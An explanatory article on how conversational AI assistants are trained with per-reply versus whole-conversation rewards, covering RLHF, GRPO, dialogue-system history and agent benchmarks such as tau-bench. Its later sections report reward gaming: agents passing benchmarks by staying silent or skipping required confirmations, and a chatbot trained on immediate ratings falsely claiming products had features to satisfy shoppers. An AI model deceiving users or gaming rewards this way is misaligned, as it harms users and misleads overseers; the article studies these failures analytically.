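# Per-message and outcome-based rewards in training conversational AI assistants

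## What does it mean to reward a reply or a whole conversation?

Conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers shape how these models treat their users partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces some behaviour, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts toward whatever scored well. A per-message reward grades a single reply on its own, where a reply is a complete message from the assistant, up to the point where the user can speak again. An outcome reward grades the whole conversation once, for instance on whether the user's task got done. Per-message rewards are quick and plentiful, but they can miss how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. An outcome reward measures what people want from the assistant, but it doesn't show which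 reply earned it, and working that out is called the credit assignment problem.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known method for training assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), normally uses per-message rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

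A well-documented early case comes from the AI company Anthropic: Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They paid crowdworkers to chat with a model about any task that text can handle. Each time the model's turn came, the interface showed two candidate replies; the worker picked the more helpful and honest one and carried on from there. (For a separate dataset on harmful behaviour, workers picked the worse one.) A typical conversation yielded about four such comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model to put a number $r$ on a reply, given the dialogue before it, so that the gap between two numbers predicts the workers' choice:

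$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

A gap of one point means that workers should prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time.

The last step trains the policy, the model that assigns probabilities to possible replies. The policy receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. A small penalty discourages drift from the starting model.

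The prompts in this experiment could be long dialogues, always ending with a message from the human side. The policy wrote only one reply to each, so training didn't include how the conversation continued. Bai and colleagues hoped to train on several replies in a row later, and noted that this would require a second model, now called a user simulator, to write the human side.

In training, the policy continued conversations that other models had written. When crowdworkers tested the models, the models wrote all the assistant messages themselves and so influenced where the conversation went. The reward model's scores during training overstated how strongly workers would prefer the newer versions, and Bai and colleagues attributed a significant part of the gap to this mismatch in contexts.

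### The bandit and the sequence

Training on one reply at a time corresponds to a contextual bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler looks at the situation (the context), pulls one lever and collects a payoff, and the game ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the RLHF version, in which the entire response counts as one action and receives a single reward.

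*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) gives the condition under which scoring each reply by itself loses nothing: the choice of action must have no effect on the next state. Machine translation researchers relied on this condition before chat assistants existed, since the translation of one sentence does not change which sentence comes next. A chat assistant's reply does change what the user writes next, though in some conversations the effect is small enough that scoring each reply by itself still works.

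The alternative is to treat the conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions in sequence. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, write it down for a conversational agent. Let $x_t$ be what arrives from the user's side before the assistant's $t$-th reply, and $a_t$ that reply. The state is the whole dialogue so far,

$$s_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots, x_t),$$

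the action is the complete reply $a_t$, and the user's answer comes from a probability distribution that depends on both:

$$x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Nobody knows $P$, which describes how people respond to what an assistant tells them, so a training method has to learn about it from real users or a simulator. Some papers nonetheless call the transition deterministic. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so because adding a reply and the answer to it to the transcript is mechanical once both exist. The uncertainty is then in what the answer will be.

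A problem is sequential if the next input depends on what the model wrote, regardless of the transcript's length. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, uses this criterion to separate interactive tasks from static dialogue data. MT-Bench, a test made of 80 two-turn dialogues, is mostly static because the dialogue is fixed in advance. By the same criterion, the Anthropic experiment was a bandit problem, however many messages its prompts contained.

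Researchers can also treat a single reply as a sequence of decisions, with each token as an action. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, note that their multi-turn theory also covers this case if the environment only appends the chosen token, with no user input between steps. A paper may therefore describe a many-step decision process and still train on one reply at a time, so the reader has to check whether a "step" is a token or a turn. *Turn-PPO* (2025) explicitly defines the action as the full response to the current query.

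### Return, value and advantage

Both pictures use the same vocabulary. A rollout is one complete conversation that the current policy generates during training. The return $G_t$ is the total reward from reply $t$ to the end of the conversation:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives four replies later adds about 0.66 to the return. With $\gamma = 1$ it adds the full 1, and with $\gamma = 0$ it adds nothing.

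The value function $V$ gives the expected return from a state when the policy $\pi$ writes all further replies. The Q-value gives the expected return when the assistant first sends a particular reply $a$ and only afterwards follows the policy. Their difference is the advantage:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a],$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

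The value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each reply, so the advantage measures how much better a reply should do than the policy's average at that point. Training raises the probability of replies with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Lambert lists several other ways to weight the updates, including the raw return, but in theory the advantage gives the least noisy updates if it can be computed accurately.

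Usually one can only estimate it. A critic is a model trained alongside the policy to predict values or Q-values. PPO (proximal policy optimization) normally uses a critic, and it also limits the size of each update. If $\rho$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big).$$

Bai and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so once a token with positive advantage becomes 1.2 times as likely as it was when the batch of rollouts began, raising its probability further does not increase the objective.

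GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without a critic. It generates a group of rollouts from the same prompt and compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the others':

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Suppose three of four conversations succeed and earn 1, and the fourth earns 0. Each success gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the failure gets about −1.73. In the multi-turn form that *Turn-PPO* describes, every turn and token in a conversation receives that conversation's advantage, so a clumsy reply in a successful conversation becomes more likely along with the good ones.

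### An ambiguous request

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant to shorten a report without saying who it is for or how short it should be. The assistant can answer immediately with its best guess, or it can ask. A rater who sees only the request and the reply gives the immediate answer 0.8 and the question 0.5, because the question doesn't shorten the report. By the end of the conversation, the user gets what they wanted 70% of the time if the assistant answered immediately and 90% if it asked.

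If the outcome reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount, each reply's Q-value is its chance of success. If the policy currently picks each reply half the time, the value of the state is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.8$, and the policy's average rater score is 0.65.

| Reply | Rater's score | Advantage on rater's score | Chance of success | Advantage on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
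| Answer at once | 0.8 | +0.15 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Ask a question | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

The same algorithm, run on the same two replies, teaches the assistant to stop asking in one case and to ask more in the other. (That 0.8 appears both as a rater's score and as the value of the state is a coincidence. The rater's 0.8 is a grade, and the other is a probability of success.)

The outcome advantages hold only for this policy. Once the assistant asks 90% of the time, the value rises to 0.88, and the advantages fall to +0.02 for asking and −0.18 for answering at once. Asking works as well as before, but the average it is compared with is higher. The Q-value of asking, 0.90, also depends on the policy, because it assumes that the assistant makes good use of the user's clarification. It would be much lower if the assistant asked and then ignored the answer.

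The numbers are invented, but researchers have raised the same difficulty about real raters. Shani and colleagues argue that a rater can hardly tell whether it is better to answer or to ask a question without seeing how the user reacts and what the assistant then does with the reaction. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary labelling pushes models toward complete but presumptuous answers. In the remedy they tested, a simulated user responds to the clarifying question, the model answers again, and the label favours whichever opening reply gets more users to the answer they expected. Ties go to the direct answer, so that the model does not learn to ask needlessly. Across three base models, training on these labels raised F1, a measure of overlap between the model's answers and the expected ones,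 by about 4–5% over training on standard labels.

This is decent evidence that what a label is based on changes what the model learns. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because Zhang and colleagues used short factual questions and simulated users. Their explanation for why people mark down clarifying questions is also still a conjecture.

### Three choices behind a reward

Three design choices can vary independently: what the judge looks at, which reply or token receives the score, and how far ahead the training objective extends. People who argue over per-message and outcome rewards often conflate them.

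A human or machine judge may look at the dialogue up to and including one reply, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. The judge may also look one exchange further, as in the clarifying-question experiment, or at the whole conversation, as in the work of Shani and colleagues, who collect preferences between two finished conversations.

Where to place the score is partly an implementation detail. Training operates on tokens, so the score has to be attached to one. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches each turn's reward to the special token that ends the assistant's message, and excludes the environment's text from the loss so that the policy learns only from tokens it generated. This placement works with any scoring method. The score could be a rater's opinion of the wording or the probability that the customer comes back next month.

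However, the placement of the reward matters a great deal when each reply is updated only on the reward attached to it. In the example of the ambiguous request, the conversation succeeded because the assistant asked a question. If the reward for the whole conversation's outcome is placed on the final reply, that informed answer gets all of it, and the question that made it possible gets none. Training can therefore be myopic, meaning that a reply is never credited for what happens after it, even when the judge sees the whole conversation.

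The discount factor $\gamma$ shows how much of a conversation the objective covers only if the reader also knows where the episode ends, so readers are most likely to get this choice wrong from a paper's list of settings. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* both use $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting. In the Anthropic experiment, the episode ended with the reply, so $\gamma = 1$ only meant that early tokens in the reply counted as much toward its score as late ones. Lambert gives this as the usual reason for the setting in RLHF. In the 2026 *Freshness-Aware* method, the episode runs over several turns, so $\gamma = 1$ gives an early reply full credit for rewards that come many messages later.

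Per-message scores can also serve a far-sighted objective. Suppose that the rater would give 0.9 to the better-informed answer that follows the clarifying question. Added up over the conversation, asking and then answering earns 1.4 against 0.8 for answering at once, and the policy learns to ask although nobody ever judged the outcome. (Sums of this kind have an obvious flaw. Every further reply with a positive score adds to the total, so the objective pays for length unless the designer corrects for it.)

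### A score on one reply that carries long-term credit

The clearest evidence that these choices can be made separately is a method from Jiang and colleagues that scores one reply at a time and still optimises the whole conversation. They start with complete conversations logged from the current policy and compute the return that followed each reply. They then train a model to predict that return from the dialogue so far and the reply, using the same supervised procedure that fits an ordinary reward model to ratings. This model estimates $Q^\pi$. Finally, they freeze it and run ordinary single-turn GRPO, in which the policy writes several candidate replies to a logged dialogue and the Q-model scores each one, without continuing the conversation any further.

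In the running example, an accurate Q-model would score the immediate answer 0.7 and the question 0.9. A group with equal numbers of both averages 0.8, so the update makes asking more likely. The score is based on the reply's expected consequences, so it is not a per-message reward, even though the training code looks just like standard RLHF, with one prompt, one reply and one number.

Jiang and colleagues show why improving single replies in this way improves whole conversations. Their condition is that, in every state, the new policy's replies have an average $Q^\pi$ at least as high as the old policy's. If the new policy writes only the first reply and the old policy writes the rest, the condition implies that the expected return is no lower than before. If the new policy also writes the second reply, the expected return still does not fall, because the condition holds in whatever state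 the conversation has reached. The same argument applies to each later reply, so the new policy can write the whole conversation without lowering the expected return.

The guarantee depends on $Q^\pi$ being right, but in practice it is estimated from the old policy's replies. If that policy almost never asked clarifying questions, the logs contain little evidence about what follows one, and the Q-model's score for asking is close to a guess. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest collecting some conversations with a deliberately more varied policy. This makes estimation harder, because the returns in those logs belong to a different policy from the one to be improved. The estimate also becomes outdated, because once the policy learns to use clarifications better, its questions are more valuable than they were in the old logs. This is one reason the method deploys the new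 policy, collects new conversations and refits the Q-model.

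## How can the success of a conversation be measured?

A model that predicts how a conversation will turn out learns from conversations with known outcomes, so someone first has to decide which ones went well. Engineers faced this problem in the 1990s with spoken dialogue systems, telephone programs that looked up trains or restaurants for callers. Success was fairly easy to define because the tasks were narrow, and researchers were training such systems on the outcomes of whole calls two decades before ChatGPT.

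### A formula for user satisfaction

Someone who phones an automated system to find a train wants the right answer quickly. A system that confirms every detail makes fewer mistakes but takes longer, so its designers need to know how much extra time is worth spending to avoid a mistake. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed in *PARADISE* to estimate this from users' satisfaction ratings.

They describe a task as a list of facts that the caller and the system have to exchange, such as the departure city and the time of the train. After a set of calls, the evaluator counts how many facts came across correctly and corrects for luck:

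$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

Here $P(A)$ is the share of facts that match the correct ones, and $P(E)$ is the share that would match by chance. Perfect calls give $\kappa = 1$ and guessing gives 0. The performance score sets this success against the costs of the dialogue:

$$\text{performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the total number of utterances or the number that repair misunderstandings. $\mathcal{N}$ puts the quantities on one scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ come from a linear regression that predicts users' survey ratings from $\kappa$ and the costs. Once the evaluator has the weights, they need no further surveys.

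Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on two train-timetable systems. System A asks the caller to confirm each detail, while System B includes the confirmation in its next question. A gets more facts right ($\kappa$ of 0.78 against 0.56), but B scores higher overall (+0.44 against −0.44) because the regression on 16 invented users weights repairs about twice as heavily as success (0.78 against 0.40). The example shows how a less accurate system can score higher, but it isn't evidence of what real callers prefer.

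Walker and colleagues point out that the formula has a gap, because $\kappa$ is the same whether the system finds an express or a slow local train. They also warn against applying the weights to other systems or tasks. That warning matters for reinforcement learning because training changes the system. The weights reflect what annoyed callers about the old policy, and the new policy may annoy them in other ways. Even so, researchers later used the formula as a reward. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that people now use PARADISE much less because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

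### NJFun, trained on the end of the call

Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) used a simpler measure in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, NJFun, was a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. It had to get three facts from the caller (an activity, a town and a time of day) through unreliable speech recognition. It could ask an open question, such as "How may I help you?", or a restrictive one, and then either confirm the answer or move on. The designers left 42 such choices open, with two options each, which makes about 4.4 trillion possible policies.

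For training, 54 AT&T employees called NJFun to carry out six set tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that opens in the morning. NJFun picked at random whenever it had a choice. The reward, given only at the end of each call, was +1 if NJFun had searched its database for exactly the right activity, town and time, and −1 otherwise.

The researchers used the 311 training calls to learn which choices led to success. They compressed each point in a call into one of 62 states, which recorded things like how confident the speech recogniser was and how often NJFun had already asked. They counted how often each choice in each state led to each next state, and used these counts to compute a Q-value for every choice. Counting works with 62 states, but it would fail if the state were the full transcript, as it is for a language model, because almost no transcript occurs twice.

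The learned policy opened with a broad question, narrowed it if it had to ask again, and mostly confirmed answers recognised with low confidence. Another 21 employees tested it in 124 calls. Task completion rose from 52% to 64%, with a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold for significance. A more lenient score that gave partial credit did improve significantly (p = 0.029).

NJFun improved on the measure it was trained on, but callers didn't rate it any higher. Their average rating went from 0.18 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, and none of the changes in the survey answers was significant.

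The gain also depended on practice. On each person's last four tasks, completion rose from 46% to 69%, while on the first two it fell from 66% to 55%, though the fall was not significant. Most of the training calls came from people who had already used NJFun a couple of times, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the learned policy suited such users best. The baseline was weak because NJFun had chosen at random during training. Singh and colleagues also compared the learned policy with five standard hand-designed ones, but they judged each of those only by the 5 to 15 training calls that happened to match it. The learned policy did not significantly beat the policy of always asking open questions and always confirming.

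### A bonus for success and a charge per turn

NJFun's reward ignores length, so a caller who needs eleven attempts counts the same as one who needs three. Later systems commonly added a small charge for each turn. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, reward a dialogue of $N$ turns with

$$R = 20 \times \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - N,$$

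where the indicator is 1 if the dialogue succeeds and 0 if it fails. Success in 6 turns earns 14, success in 12 turns earns 8, and failure after 5 turns earns −5.

Whether an extra turn increases the expected reward depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 20, it does if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. In the earlier example of the ambiguous request, the user succeeds 70% of the time if the assistant answers at once and 90% if it asks first. Answering at once takes one turn and has an expected reward of $20 \times 0.7 - 1 = 13$. Asking first takes two turns and has an expected reward of $20 \times 0.9 - 2 = 16$. If the bonus were only 4, the expected rewards would be 1.8 and 1.6, and training would teach the assistant not to ask.

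The convention can train an assistant to give up on long tasks. A success after 25 turns earns −5, the same as a failure after 5, so when a task is likely to take that long, giving up in the first few turns earns a higher reward. This hardly mattered for restaurant enquiries, where successful calls took fewer than ten turns on average.

The reward includes a penalty for each reply, but the policy learns from the total. CollabLLM, a 2025 method for training language-model assistants, similarly combines a task score, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of the conversation.

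### Users who misjudge their own success

The bonus depends on someone knowing whether the dialogue succeeded. In one example from Su and colleagues, a paid test user has instructions to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The user gets the phone number but forgets to ask for the address. The call failed according to the instructions, but the user reports a success because they received everything they asked for.

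Outside an experiment, there are no instructions to check a conversation against, so the only measure left is the user's judgment of whether it succeeded. Crowdworkers often give this judgment carelessly, and real users often hang up before giving one. Earlier researchers dealt with unreliable judgments by training only on dialogues where the user's judgment agreed with the instructions. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, this method took about 700 dialogues to get 500 usable ones, and it still required knowing the user's goal.

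An alternative is a model that estimates the probability of success from a numerical summary of the whole dialogue, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. If the probability is between 15% and 85%, the system asks the user, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" Otherwise it uses the estimate as the reward. The model allows for wrong answers, so one odd answer does not change its estimates much.

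Su and colleagues tested this with crowdworkers who phoned a guide to restaurants in Cambridge. Between the 500th and the 850th training dialogue, users reported success in 90.9% of calls with the policy trained on the estimates and 87.1% with the policy trained directly on users' answers. The two policies had not differed significantly earlier in training. The estimator triggered a request for feedback in only 454 of 2,550 dialogues, about 18%.

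The estimator was much worse at identifying failures. Of the 2,096 dialogues it rated without asking the user, users considered 204 failures. The estimator identified only 52% of those, so the policy was given the full bonus for roughly a hundred failed calls. Su and colleagues attribute this to imbalanced data, since more than 90% of these dialogues had succeeded. The problem grows as the policy improves, because the estimator has fewer failures to learn from.

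### The final state of the database

Some language-model assistants change records as well as talk, and their developers can go back to a check like NJFun's. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an online shop or an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. The agent can look up and change database entries, and it has to follow a written company policy. The reward is

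$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

One way to score a conversation is to multiply two factors. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. She accepts that she may only be able to do the return or the exchange, but wants to know how much each would save her. The agent succeeds if the return is the only change in the database and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64, however it words them.

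This works because the task writers refined each script until the policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one correct result. But a reward of 1 does not guarantee a good conversation. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can break company policy by issuing the return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass.

They also measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of $k$ attempts. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ trials, the estimate is

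$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. At the launch in June 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. It solved about 25% of the shop tasks eight times out of eight. If every task had the same 61% chance, that figure would be only 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and very poor on others, which the average conceals.

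The successors to τ-bench keep its check but make the tasks harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) adds telecom support, where the simulated customer also has tools and the agent must talk them through some steps. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports the two parts of success separately for the shop and the airline, so readers can see whether an agent got the records wrong or forgot to tell the customer something.

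On 18 March 2026, Sierra released *τ³-Bench*, which added a banking domain with 698 internal documents. GPT-5.2 solved 25.5% of the banking tasks on one attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) dates this result to May 2026. Leading models routinely pass 80% on the older domains. For spoken conversations, Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that scores rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Sierra builds customer-service agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its tasks and code are public.

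Comparing records exactly makes it hard for an agent to pass through what it says alone. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed a successful τ-bench conversation with one database change corrupted, and the score fell from 1 to 0. An agent also fails if it takes extra actions that nobody requested. Sierra describes agents that correctly order a replacement card but then also file a fraud dispute.

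Doing nothing is another matter. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than GPT-4o managed at launch, and 6% of the shop tasks. In many airline tasks the right response is to refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A refusal leaves the database as it was, and so does silence. (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* counts 5 of the 115 shop tasks, a little over 4%.)

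These errors can make scores too high or too low. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, counts empty and malformed outputs as failures, which alone lowered small models' scores substantially. Repairing tasks with faulty answers raised strong models' scores. Sierra also corrected many of the older tasks in March 2026, partly in response to outside audits, so earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable.

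Giving an agent credit for staying silent on a refusal task distorts a leaderboard's ranking. It does more harm as a training reward, because each such rollout makes silence more likely, and silence is much easier to learn than an airline's refund rules.

### Ratings, judges and hindsight

Most conversations with a general assistant leave no database to inspect. Developers can instead ask the user for a rating, track engagement signals such as whether the user returns, or have a language model judge the transcript. A language model costs little, can follow detailed criteria, and won't leave without giving a rating, as a user might. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault in failed τ-bench runs. The models could read the transcripts, the company policy and the answer key.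 In ordinary use there is no answer key, so the model has to judge by how the conversation reads.

Users and language models also share a problem of timing. If they judge at the end of the conversation, they judge before anyone has acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives an assistant a reason to mislead. Let $U(s)$ be what the user eventually gets out of the advice if the world is in state $s$, for instance if the recommended television really has the right resolution. In simplified form,

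$$\text{immediate rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad \text{hindsight rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[U(s)].$$

In the immediate rating, $b$ is what the user believes after talking to the assistant. The assistant can raise this rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. In the hindsight rating, a separate world model $P_W$, which does not see the conversation, supplies the facts. The assistant's words still influence what the user chooses, but not how that choice turns out.

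Liang and colleagues tested the idea on shopping advice. Only the chatbot could see a table of three products and their features. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, played the customer, simulated what happened next and picked the better of two conversations, so no human feedback went into the training. One version of the chatbot learned from judgements made straight after the conversation, and the other from judgements made after the simulated customer had found out about the product. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

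When a chatbot was trained on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, but neither did. The version trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the televisions had it.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the two chatbots in ten scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could return it. Afterward, all participants rated the service again.

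| Judgements used in training | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those ratings would see no reason to prefer the honest, hindsight-trained chatbot. People's first ratings of that chatbot correlated with their true utility (p = 0.0005), but their first ratings of the other chatbot showed no detectable correlation (p = 0.47). Ratings could therefore track real outcomes when a developer checks them, but stop doing so after the developer trains a model on them.

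The study is good evidence that people can be satisfied with advice that harms them, but it greatly simplifies shopping. Participants chose from a short menu of questions, read answers that the model had generated in advance, and had no money of their own at stake. People who bought nothing also received no new information before their second rating, so the ratings would not reflect the harm to customers if a chatbot talked them out of a suitable product.

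### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Delay | Noise | Coverage | How a policy can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check against a known goal (NJFun, τ-bench) | None after the conversation | Low if the tasks are sound | Tasks with a result that someone specified beforehand | Stay silent where no change is correct, skip required confirmations |
| User's rating at the end | Short, but many users never answer | High | Nearly any conversation | Raise false hopes |
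| Learned estimate of success | None | Moderate, with many missed failures | Conversations like those in its training data | Imitate the pattern of successful conversations |
| Language model as judge | Seconds | Depends on the criteria and on what the judge can verify | Any transcript | Make claims that the judge cannot check |
| Rating in hindsight | Possibly weeks with real consequences, seconds with simulated ones | Depends on how accurate the simulation is | Advice with consequences that someone can observe or simulate | Steer users toward choices with hidden consequences |

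Some of the entries on gaming are inferences from how the measures work. The experiments directly support two of them, the silent agent and the false hopes.

In training, noise is usually less of a problem than a loophole, because random errors partly cancel out over many conversations. Collecting more conversations doesn't close a loophole, since every rollout that uses it earns the same undeserved reward. In the Cambridge experiment, learning directly from users' unreliable answers lowered reported success by about four percentage points. In the shopping study, learning from systematically mistimed judgements left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The two experiments are too different to compare exactly, but they suggest that a developer should look for loopholes in a measure before paying for more ratings.

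## When is it enough to reward each reply?

Measuring an outcome requires a finished conversation and usually a willing user or an answer key. A developer can avoid most of these requirements by grading single replies. A conversation with eight assistant replies has one outcome but can yield eight grades, each tied to a particular reply. Graders can also compare several versions of a reply in the same context, whereas a real user continues the conversation from only one of them.

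The developer also gets grades sooner, because graders don't have to wait for the conversation to end. If two graders disagree, a third can decide by reading one reply and the dialogue before it. The developer doesn't need a model of the user either, because the logs contain everything the user wrote before the reply, and training doesn't depend on what the user would write next.

### Long dialogues, graded one reply at a time

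Training on multi-turn dialogues can still mean grading one reply at a time. The Chinese company StepFun describes a recent case in its *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that listens to speech and answers in text. Its reward has the form

$$r = \phi\big(\mathcal{R}(H,\, y,\, y_{\text{ref}};\, c)\big),$$

where $H$ is the dialogue so far, $y$ the policy's reply, $y_{\text{ref}}$ a reference reply to the same dialogue, and $c$ an optional list of criteria. A reward model $\mathcal{R}$ judges which reply is better and by how much, and $\phi$ turns the judgment into a number. The report's introduction describes human preferences over "end-to-end interactions", but nothing that happens after $y$ enters the formula.

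A reward like this can still teach an assistant to use the earlier conversation, since the judge's score can depend on whether a reply follows an instruction from five messages ago. On a spoken test of memory, instruction-keeping and consistency, the model scored 41.2, up from 24.6 for its predecessor. That gain reflects the whole training recipe, which included supervised training on multi-turn dialogues, so the reward's own contribution is unclear. StepFun describes a similar method in its later *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026), where the reward model compares candidate replies with references and the training data mixes multi-turn dialogues with single prompts. Both reports come from one company, so they don't show how common the practice is.

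OpenAI's human reviewers also rate individual replies, according to documents leaked to the news site 404 Media. In the site's report, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) says that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate and critique the replies. Other outlets added detail but no independent evidence. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, reviewers first summarise what the user was trying to do and then rate several versions of the reply from one to seven. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the rules allow ChatGPT, for example, to say that it found some information but not to claim experience as a chef.

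Without knowing how the user responded, a reviewer can spot a false claim to be a chef, but will find it much harder to judge whether a reply helped the conversation. Even if the log includes the user's next message, that message responds only to the version of the reply that ChatGPT sent. The ratings could be used to train a reward model, to test a model, or both, so the leak is better evidence of how people label replies than of what OpenAI's training optimises.

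### What the score has to get right

A per-message reward can be useful without measuring the outcome, as long as it puts the possible replies in the right order. Suppose that the policy $\pi$ will write all later replies. The reward $r$ is sufficient at a point $s$ in the conversation if, for any two replies $a$ and $b$ that the policy might write there,

$$r(s,a) > r(s,b) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad Q^\pi(s,a) > Q^\pi(s,b).$$

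Rewarding each reply is enough if, at any point in a conversation, the replies with higher grades also have better expected outcomes. Shifting probability from lower-graded replies to higher-graded ones then improves the expected outcome too. An accurate Q-value meets this condition by definition, since it is the expected outcome after a given reply, so a learned Q-value can replace the grader.

This requirement is weaker than the bandit condition, under which the reply has no effect on what comes next. This one allows the reply to change the user's next message, as long as the change doesn't reverse the order.

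The right order is enough if the trained policy always picks the top reply. It usually doesn't, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps some randomness in the policy. For a single reply and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\,r(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The odds between two replies now depend on the difference between their scores.

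For the user who wants a shorter report, asking first leads to success 90% of the time and answering at once 70%. Both replies start out equally likely, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the scores equal the Q-values, they differ by 0.2, so the odds of asking are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, and the assistant asks 88% of the time. If a grader ranks the replies in the same order but scores them only 0.02 apart, the odds fall to 1.2 to 1. The assistant then asks 55% of the time, and users succeed in 81% of conversations instead of 88%.

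The sizes of the differences therefore matter as well. Adding the same amount to every reply at a given point does no harm, but shrinking the gaps at some points and not at others distorts the policy. (GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so only the relative sizes of the gaps survive.)

### Two requests

The grader in the original example gave 0.8 to the immediate answer and 0.5 to the question. That is the wrong order, so the reward fails the condition.

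The same grades would be right for a worse assistant. If it tended to ignore users' answers to its questions, so that asking led to success only 60% of the time, answering at once would be the better choice and the grader's order would be correct. That order can become wrong as the assistant gets better at using clarifications, because the Q-value of asking rises while the grade stays at 0.5. A fixed grade has to match the outcomes for every policy that training passes through, not just the first one. Training could also prevent the improvement, since an assistant that rarely asks gets little practice at using the answers.

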